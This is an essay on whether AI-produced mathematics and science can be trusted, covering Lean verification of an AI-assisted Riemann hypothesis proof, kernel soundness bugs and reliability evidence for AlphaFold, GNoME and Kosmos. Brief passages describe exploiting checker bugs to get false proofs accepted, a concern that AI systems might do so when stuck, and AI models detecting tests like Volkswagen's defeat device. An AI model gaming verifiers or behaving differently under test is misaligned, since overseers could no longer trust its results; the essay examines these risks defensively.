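Mathematics ought to be the easiest field in which to trust a result that nobody understands, because a machine can check whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. People have disagreed about whether such a check is enough since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map, a result known as the four-colour theorem.

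### The four-colour debate

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, they showed how to shrink any map that contains it, and how to turn a four-colouring of the smaller map into a four-colouring of the original. Four colours must be enough for the smaller map, because it is smaller than the smallest map that needs five. So four are enough for the original too, which contradicts the assumption. They drew up the list largely by hand, but a computer spent about 1,200 hours testing the arrangements, which is more work than anyone could repeat by hand.

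The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the four-colour proof meant changing what counts as a proof. An ordinary proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and check all of it. Readers of the four-colour proof had to accept a report of what a machine did, much as they would accept a report of a laboratory experiment, so Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who wins over Earth's mathematicians with proofs they can follow and then announces results whose proofs are too long for them. Eventually they accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same logical form, even if people had better reasons to trust computers than to trust Simon.

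Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to be able to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability isn't part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that ordinary proofs also depend on calculations. Anyone who relies on her own long multiplication assumes that she made no mistakes, which is an empirical belief about herself. So if the four-colour theorem is partly empirical, a lot of older mathematics is too.

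The history of the theorem supports these replies. Kempe's 1879 proof was easy to survey, yet mathematicians took eleven years to find its flaw. When a German student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked part of Appel and Haken's proof around 1981, he found a mistake in the part done by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it. But Tymoczko's concern about the computer was reasonable, because Appel and Haken had written their programs for a single job and readers had no easy way to tell whether the programs were right. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research largely removed this difficulty by writing a later version of the proof in Coq, a language similar to Lean. Readers then had to trust only the small checking program that Coq uses for every proof.

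### What a kernel does

Lean checks proofs with a program called the kernel, which Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls a small trusted component that has to check every proof before anyone considers it sound. The kernel doesn't search for proofs and needs no mathematical insight, because it only confirms that the pieces of a proof fit together.

Suppose Lean's library contains a theorem saying that the square of every even number is even. Lean treats this theorem as a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is even, and returns a proof that the number's square is even. If someone supplies the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even, the kernel accepts the output as a proof that 6<sup>2</sup> is even. If they supply 7 with the proof about 6, the kernel rejects that proof because it has the wrong type. A long proof consists of a huge number of steps like this one, and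 the kernel checks them in the same way whether a professor or an AI system wrote them.

Authors can leave gaps in a Lean proof. The placeholder "sorry" lets an unfinished proof compile, and anyone can add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. But Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can see whether the author assumed anything unusual.

### Seventeen million lines

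The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another complex number. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and many theorems assume that Riemann was right.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found his proof by working with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted three days later that this figure was a joke, and puts the real length at 60,000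 pages. Alpöge said he had let the text grow because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, tested the proof on the day of its release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), he reported that the code consists of 175,187 modules and that the raw proof, exported as a single file, takes up 61.6 gigabytes. A person would need years just to read that much code, but one of the programs he used checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

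A year earlier, it would have been less clear what such a check established. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's chat forum that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for proofs from people or AI systems that might be trying to cheat. There was also no guidance on how to use Lean to verify an important or contentious theorem. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London provided some guidance in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), listing four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one that an AI system wrote.

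### Buzzard's four questions

**Does the Lean statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?** Buzzard gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> never equals c<sup>n</sup> for positive whole numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. His Lean version is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. A machine cannot tell that the author meant something else, so a person has to read the statement.

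For the Riemann hypothesis, there was very little to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines for the statements in the release and twenty-four with the list of axioms. The hypothesis itself takes two lines, which were already in Mathlib. They mean that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½ (`s.re = 1 / 2`).

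Without the first condition in those two lines, the statement would be false, since the zeta function is zero at −2 and the real part of −2 isn't ½. The second condition is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's definition happens to give it a value of about −0.977 there. An early draft omitted this condition, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers. It isn't 0, so the condition makes no difference, but someone had to notice that it might. The Lean and Mathlib communities said that experts in both Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement.

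Alpöge also proved four other statements. Three of them extend the result to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Those three were not in Mathlib, so readers had to examine them afresh. Two of the three apply only where the real part of s is strictly greater than 0. Artificial Wasteland shows that changing "greater than" to "at least" would make both false. The more general one would fail because some Dirichlet L-functions have a column of zeros where the real part of s is 0. The other covers only a narrower class, the primitive L-functions, and would fail because some of those are zero at s = 0.

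**Does the code compile?** Checking this requires a large enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof without an error. By the next day, dozens of people had done the same and obtained identical copies of the raw proof.

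**Does the code prove that statement, or one that only looks like it?** An author could change a definition deep inside the code so that a familiar-looking statement meant something trivial. To rule this out, Lean users put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, then run a program called the comparator to check that the proof establishes exactly that statement. According to Lean's documentation, a pass also means that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. The guarantee assumes that the kernel is correct and that the code can't escape the comparator's sandbox. The comparator and a second, independently written program both confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. All five of his theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

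**Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?** Several other people have written checkers for Lean, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. Nanoda, which is written in a different programming language, accepted the Riemann proof in just under 28 minutes. Another, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five modules but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two more checkers returned no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported file when Sutherland wrote up his results that evening, but the Lean and Mathlib communities reported the next day that it had accepted the proof. All these programs read a plain data file, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with them.

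### Bugs in the kernel

The last question had become urgent only that summer. Lean users had found very few serious bugs in the kernel over the years, but in 2026 AI systems became very good at finding them. In July Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that to exploit the bug, a malicious program had to run alongside the kernel, and that such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The comparator was not vulnerable.

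The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's disproof was invalid, because the kernel was skipping part of its checking for one complicated kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so anyone with that proof could have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis, or its opposite, in a few more lines. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

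This bug got past the comparator. Nanoda didn't have it but had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges. Several checkers protect well against accidents, but an author who wants a false proof accepted can look for a flaw in each. Some people worried that AI systems would learn to do this when a real proof was too hard to find. Breitner, who works on Lean, called this concern theoretical. He had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had told it to.

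The Lean community responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers, and a public comparison now lists 36. But Breitner thought the solution was a checker with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. On 30 July, he started by asking Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in the language of set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. This could show that a particular proof was sound, but not that the checker always was. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He then built con-leche, which comes with a general proof of its own soundness, and had just finished it when Alpöge released the Riemann proof. Con-leche was the program that checked the exported file in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

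A computer checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a sceptic can ask what checked the computer, and so on without end. The proof also assumes set theory, although a contradiction there would undermine most of mathematics, not just Lean. But several programs by different authors would all have had to miss a mistake in the Riemann proof, including one whose soundness people can examine separately. Few theorems of any length have been checked so thoroughly.

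### Statements nobody has checked

Buzzard's first question is much harder to answer for some other theorems. The classification of finite simple groups is a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the original proof that the list is complete filled more than 10,000 journal pages. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof in Lean. To read the statement, a person must go through about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI system wrote. These include definitions of all the sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to none of the regular families. Mathlib still lacks most of these definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the AI-written definitions of the sporadic groups.

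He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence against one kind of mistake. If the AI system had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. But if a definition were so loose that it also included other groups, the theorem would be weaker than mathematicians think and easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal the mistake. There is even less evidence when nobody has a proof yet, as with a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The statement of that version relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

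Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see, but people still have to look for it. OpenAI's October release contained many papers with Lean code. Reports on the release give several totals, mostly because they count different things. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts papers, while TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) also counts the groups OpenAI sorted them into, roughly one per problem.

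| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave its model | TechSpot |
| 722 | Papers | Retraction Watch |
| 372 | Problems, some with several papers | Leech and colleagues |
| 377 | Results, as counted by Quanta Magazine | Torres |
| About 325 | Papers with some Lean code (45 percent of 722) | Xena |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code | Xena |
| About 156 | Problems with a complete Lean certificate (42 percent of 372) | Leech and colleagues |

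The difference between 325 and 290 may arise because Quanta counted separately a few results that OpenAI grouped together, and because some theorems take up more than one paper. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27 percent.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were ready. Still, a reader who saw Lean code next to the paper could easily assume that a machine had checked the proof of the conjecture.

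Running the code doesn't reveal this kind of gap. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all of OpenAI's Lean proofs and confirming their internal consistency without understanding any of them. This tests whether the code is valid, but not whether it proves the right theorem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard wrote a month later that people had still not run all his tests on many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect failures.

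For some results the comparison is quick. One of the papers proves that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part is above 7/8. This was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, though Alpöge's proof overtook it within weeks. The paper is 199 pages long, but its Lean statement is only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, so a trick would be hard to hide.

The release also suggests that the checks are worth the effort. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. It repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Written proofs can also depend on each other in ways that are hard to track. A 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either at the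 time. In Lean, an author has to prove such results or list them as assumptions.

### When the paper and the code disagree

Even when the Lean statement is right, the Lean proof may not be the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level claim that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that wrongly factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup> and says that both factors are never negative. At x = 0, the original expression equals 1 but the factorized one equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Lean had therefore verified the claim, which is true, without checking the written proof.

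Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, along with a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function (measures of how sharply it changes). The Lean code uses five, so it proves a weaker result, and it sums a different infinite series to do so. Another estimate, concerning pressure, has different terms in the code and is proved there by a substantially different argument.

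They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The mismatch matters to people who want to use the paper's results in other work. A mathematician who borrows the lemma may think a machine has checked it, when the machine checked a weaker one. To confirm the lemma as stated, she would have to work through the paper's proof herself or wait for a referee to do it.

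Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that works in every case but implies little about any particular case. When they directed ChatGPT to the lemma, it found the discrepancy in less than three and a half minutes. Authors could ask an AI system for comparisons like that throughout a paper before publishing it, though the results would only be evidence of a match, not proof.

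Torres points out that this problem did not arise with the Riemann proof because there was no written version that could have conflicted with it. But readers now want one, and whatever mathematicians write will also need checking.

### A proof that explains nothing

Some philosophers think that Alpöge's code is not a proof in the full sense. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share it. This lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians do trust each other's results in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone.

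Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a related objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that people have verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean can do the sceptic's job of rejecting every step that doesn't follow, but a human sceptic also asks questions that force the prover to sharpen his ideas, and she learns from the answers.

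On the other side, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" in the proof. Aaronson expected it to hold up because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but he thought distilling the ideas would take years.

The objection about authority is weaker than it looks. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can run the checks without having to believe Alpöge, Anthropic or Sutherland. Tymoczko's Martian gave his audience no such check. Someone who runs the checks still has to trust the computer, but someone who reads a long proof has to trust her own memory, as Detlefsen and Luker pointed out. Mathematicians also relied on one another's word well before AI. Probably very few people have read all 10,000 pages of the original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete, and mathematicians still use the result.

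Readability isn't a good guide to correctness, either. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it. People could read and discuss the draft, which is what De Toffoli and Duede ask for, but it still had problems. De Toffoli and Duede accept that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. They also note the usual explanation of why such proofs are convincing anyway, which is that someone could in principle turn them into formal ones. If that is the explanation, it would be odd to doubt a result because its author supplied the formal proof first.

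The length of the code was partly an accident. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six different kernels accepted it. At five seconds a line, a person could read it in under three weeks, though following such dense code would take much longer. It's no longer absurd to imagine someone surveying the whole proof, but they might confirm every line and still not understand why the theorem is true.

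This makes understanding the more serious part of De Toffoli and Duede's objection. Buzzard accepts that the theorem is proved, but McBurnett quotes him as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the release, it was 265 pages long but still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that his profession should give more credit for digesting proofs and less for being first to find them.

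The missing explanation matters more for some uses of the theorem than for others. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could show that it always gives the right answer only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge proved the form of the hypothesis that Miller's test needs, so a programmer can now rely on the test without reading the proof. The kernel's certificate is of little use to a number theorist who wants to adapt Alpöge's method to a different problem, because it doesn't show which ideas made the proof work.

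## How can findings be trusted when nothing can be proved?

No proof checker can verify that a drug works or a bridge will hold, because nobody can derive such facts from axioms. People rely on tests and experience instead, as surgeons did with ether. They can come to trust an AI system's findings in the same way if somebody can find out often enough whether those findings were right.

### Opaque processes

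Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know every element of it that matters to whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. He was writing about computer simulations, such as those used to forecast the weather, which involve more calculations than any person or group could examine. Hardwig's physicists had done their experiment themselves, so somebody knew about each part of it, whereas nobody has looked at most of the steps in a weather simulation.

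In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) point out that a person can fail to know the steps in two ways. She may have no access to them, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly, or she may have them all but be unable to work through them. For example, anyone can download the original Riemann proof, but nobody could survey all of it.

Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher can still be justified in believing a result if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared reliable processes to good espresso machines. A bad machine may make an equally good cup, but a good machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too. Goldman's theory doesn't require a person to know that her process is reliable, but Durán and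 Formanek add that researchers must be able to give reasons for thinking it is. They list four kinds of evidence, which Durán later called reliability indicators.

| Indicator | What people check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the program solves its equations correctly, and whether its results match measurements | Forecasters compare a forecast with the next day's weather |
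| Robustness | Whether models with different structures give the same result | Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agree on when it will peak |
| History of successes and failures | How well similar methods have worked before | Engineers choose a network design that has worked in earlier projects |
| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists accept the assumptions and find the results plausible | An epidemiologist questions an infection rate that looks too high |

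Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself and generally put more weight on verification and validation. Agreement between models can also mislead if the models share assumptions. The two Italian simulations started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake in those conditions would have affected both.

### Is a reliable process enough?

Durán and Formanek require researchers to justify their trust in the indicators too, but admit that they cannot say where the chain of justification ends. This is a gap in the theory, but ordinary laboratory measurements have the same gap, and scientists manage to use them.

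A more practical objection is that a system can be accurate without detecting what its users think it detects. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, so given one photo from each group, it would pick out the criminal about 95 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had probably detected some real difference between the two sets of photos. But that difference may have had nothing to do with crime. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West suggested that the network was detecting smiles, because the two sets came from different sources and people tend to choose flattering pictures of themselves for the web.

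Durán argues that no level of accuracy could justify calling someone a criminal because of his face, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions. He therefore adds two indicators to the list: whether a system makes sense given accepted science, and whether other researchers have debated and replicated its results. He doesn't say how to weigh indicators that conflict. This would matter for a system that detected cancer accurately from a pattern that radiologists considered meaningless, though it hardly matters for the face classifier.

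Humphreys has since objected that a few terrible errors can undermine a system that is nearly always right. A face-recognition program might identify thousands of suspects correctly and then place an innocent man at a murder scene. The error would barely change the program's accuracy, but Humphreys thinks it could be a good reason to stop calling the program reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that such errors occur when an indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, so people should improve the indicators. That is sensible advice after an error, but it can be very hard to know beforehand which indicator is missing.

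*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) finds that AI systems are not quite like either instruments or witnesses. Scientists understand how most of their instruments work, and they can hold a witness accountable for her testimony. They can usually do neither with an AI system, so they rely more on tests.

### A blind test for proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Nobody can follow how its network gets from a chain to a shape, but laboratories can check its predictions by measuring the shapes independently, for instance with X-rays.

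The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP (2026), has organised a blind test every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to determine a structure provide its sequence, and teams submit predictions before the structure becomes public. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the category they judge, then compare the predictions with the structure.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets in 2024. Accuracy for single proteins had stopped rising, probably because the remaining differences are no larger than the uncertainty in the measurements. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, the teams got the overall fold of every target right.

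The test also shows where the methods fail. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* describes more than 30 percent of the targets with several chains as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Many were antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise, which are important in medicine. Predictions for RNA were very poor unless a related structure was already known. The organisers concentrated on these weak areas in 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including antibody complexes, but a first place doesn't show that the predictions were accurate enough to use.

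AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) tested these scores against laboratory structures. It measured errors in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share with an error over 2 Å |
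|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

A biologist can use the scores to see which parts of a prediction to doubt, which is often more useful than knowing the average accuracy. But even in the highest confidence band, one amino acid in ten was off by more than 2 Å. Terwilliger and colleagues also looked at side chains, the parts of a protein that often bind to a drug. In regions where AlphaFold was at least moderately confident, 7 percent of the predicted side chains clearly contradicted the X-ray data. The figure was 2 percent when they compared pairs of laboratory structures of the same protein. They recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment.

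### 2.2 million crystals

*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that another Google DeepMind system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones that could be useful in technology. GNoME's neural network estimated the energy of candidate crystals, and a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics checked the promising ones. The team then added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

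A crystal counted as stable if it could not lower its energy by breaking down into other compounds. About 2.2 million crystals passed this test against previously known compounds, but only about 380,000 still passed when the team also compared the new crystals with one another.

The team therefore checked GNoME's predictions with the same kind of calculation that had supplied its training data. This was good evidence about calculated energies, but a chemist also wants to know whether she can make the crystal, whether somebody already has, and what she could do with it. The team reported that laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable crystals, or about one in 500. This shows that some of the predictions were right, but the 736 were not a random sample, so they are weak evidence about the others.

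Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), specialists in such compounds, examined the claim in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. 404 Media reported that they randomly sampled the 380,000 structures and found none that was credible, useful and novel. They also objected to the word "material", which they would reserve for compounds with some demonstrated use. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the crystals other laboratories had made.

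Both sides could be right, because a crystal can have a low calculated energy and still be useless or only a minor variation on a known compound. By 2025, Nature was reporting similar complaints about materials from Microsoft's and Meta's AI systems, and Cheetham said that he and Seshadri had found "quite a lot of things that were ridiculous" in GNoME's list. The list also includes 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, which chemists can test and which might improve batteries. A fair test of the whole list would be to try to make a few hundred crystals chosen at random, though a failure might only mean that the chemist had used the wrong recipe.

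### When a track record stops being evidence

Suppose a hospital tests an AI system on 300 patients and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. At 95 percent confidence, the hospital can rule out only those error rates that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. The borderline case is

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099.

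The perfect record is therefore compatible with an error rate of almost 1 percent, or nearly 10,000 errors in a million patients. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, the hospital would need about three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 cases were scans of ten patients, and the system tended to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the hospital would effectively have only ten trials. A perfect record would then be compatible with an error rate of 26 percent.

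A record can also lose its value when conditions change. The guidance software for the Ariane 5 rocket reused modules that had worked on Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 flew a different path, and its horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Durán notes that formal verification of the module would have caught the error. He also describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. Some of that mismatch may reflect differences in medical practice rather than errors, but the American record was still a poor guide to how well Watson would match doctors elsewhere. A new version of an AI model raises the same problem.

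Some failures take years to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. Researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in some of the daughters until 1971, when those daughters were in their teens or twenties. A one-year trial would have missed the cancer, however many families took part. Other claims are impractical to test repeatedly. A government can't introduce hundreds of versions of its pension system and wait forty years to compare them.

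A system may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory results were accurate, but regulators could not use them to judge emissions in ordinary driving. Engineers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested too, so their developers also need evidence from ordinary use.

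### AI systems that do research

AI systems now carry out whole research projects, and each project may address a new question, which makes it harder to build up a track record. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured how often one such system is right. The system, also called Kosmos, is made by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and an aim, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. It then writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites a paper or an analysis.

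The team took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts repeated the analysis or searched the literature themselves, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Checked | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Findings from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
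| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate when it interpreted what its findings meant, which is usually what a scientist most wants to know. Its accuracy at this kind of synthesis is uncertain, because 11 correct out of 19 is compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 77 percent. The team also chose the three reports as representative of Kosmos's work, and another three might have given different results.

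In one run, Kosmos drew a conclusion that went further than its data. It analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as human researchers had concluded in then-unpublished work. It also ruled out that the brains were making more of these building blocks from scratch. But the data showed only the amount of each chemical, not how quickly cells were producing it, so Mitchener and colleagues say this second conclusion cannot be definitive.

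Errors add up when a conclusion depends on several statements. If each of five statements has a 79.4 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 32 percent.

Checking can also take much longer than the research. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do one data analysis. At those rates, redoing everything in an average run would take about four months. Repeating one analysis for each of the 55 data statements and reading one paper for each of the 28 literature statements would take 117 hours, or about three working weeks. Checking the 19 interpretations would take additional time.

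Outside experts can sometimes find a problem faster if they know where to look. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the lab's X-ray data and concluded, about six weeks after publication, that it had made no new materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds that the automated analysis had misidentified. *The Crystal Isometry Principle has made transparent the black boxes* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2024) cites the A-Lab and GNoME as examples of the mistakes people make when they rely on black boxes.

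AI models have improved a great deal since Kosmos appeared in November 2025. Newer research systems probably make fewer errors, but they may still have difficulty judging their own work. In December 2026, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether general-purpose coding agents could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of known proteins and much worse when they couldn't. When they had to choose the best of their own attempts, they did barely better than chance. A biologist using them would therefore have no equivalent of AlphaFold's confidence scores to help her identify which predictions to doubt.

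### When is reliability enough to act on?

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that a reliable process gives people reasons to use its results in their decisions, though later evidence can overturn those reasons. How strong those reasons need to be depends largely on what happens if the result is wrong.

Reliability without understanding is enough when an error will show up before it does much harm. *AlphaFold two years on* describes an attempt to solve 215 protein structures from X-ray data, starting from AlphaFold's predictions. The usual method, which starts from a similar known structure, had probably failed for these proteins. The attempt succeeded for 208 of them. The researchers didn't need to understand AlphaFold, because a bad prediction would not have fitted the X-ray data. Even a 58 percent chance of being right can be good enough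 for a lead. If Kosmos proposes a mechanism that a laboratory can test in two weeks, and a correct answer would save six months, the test is worth doing.

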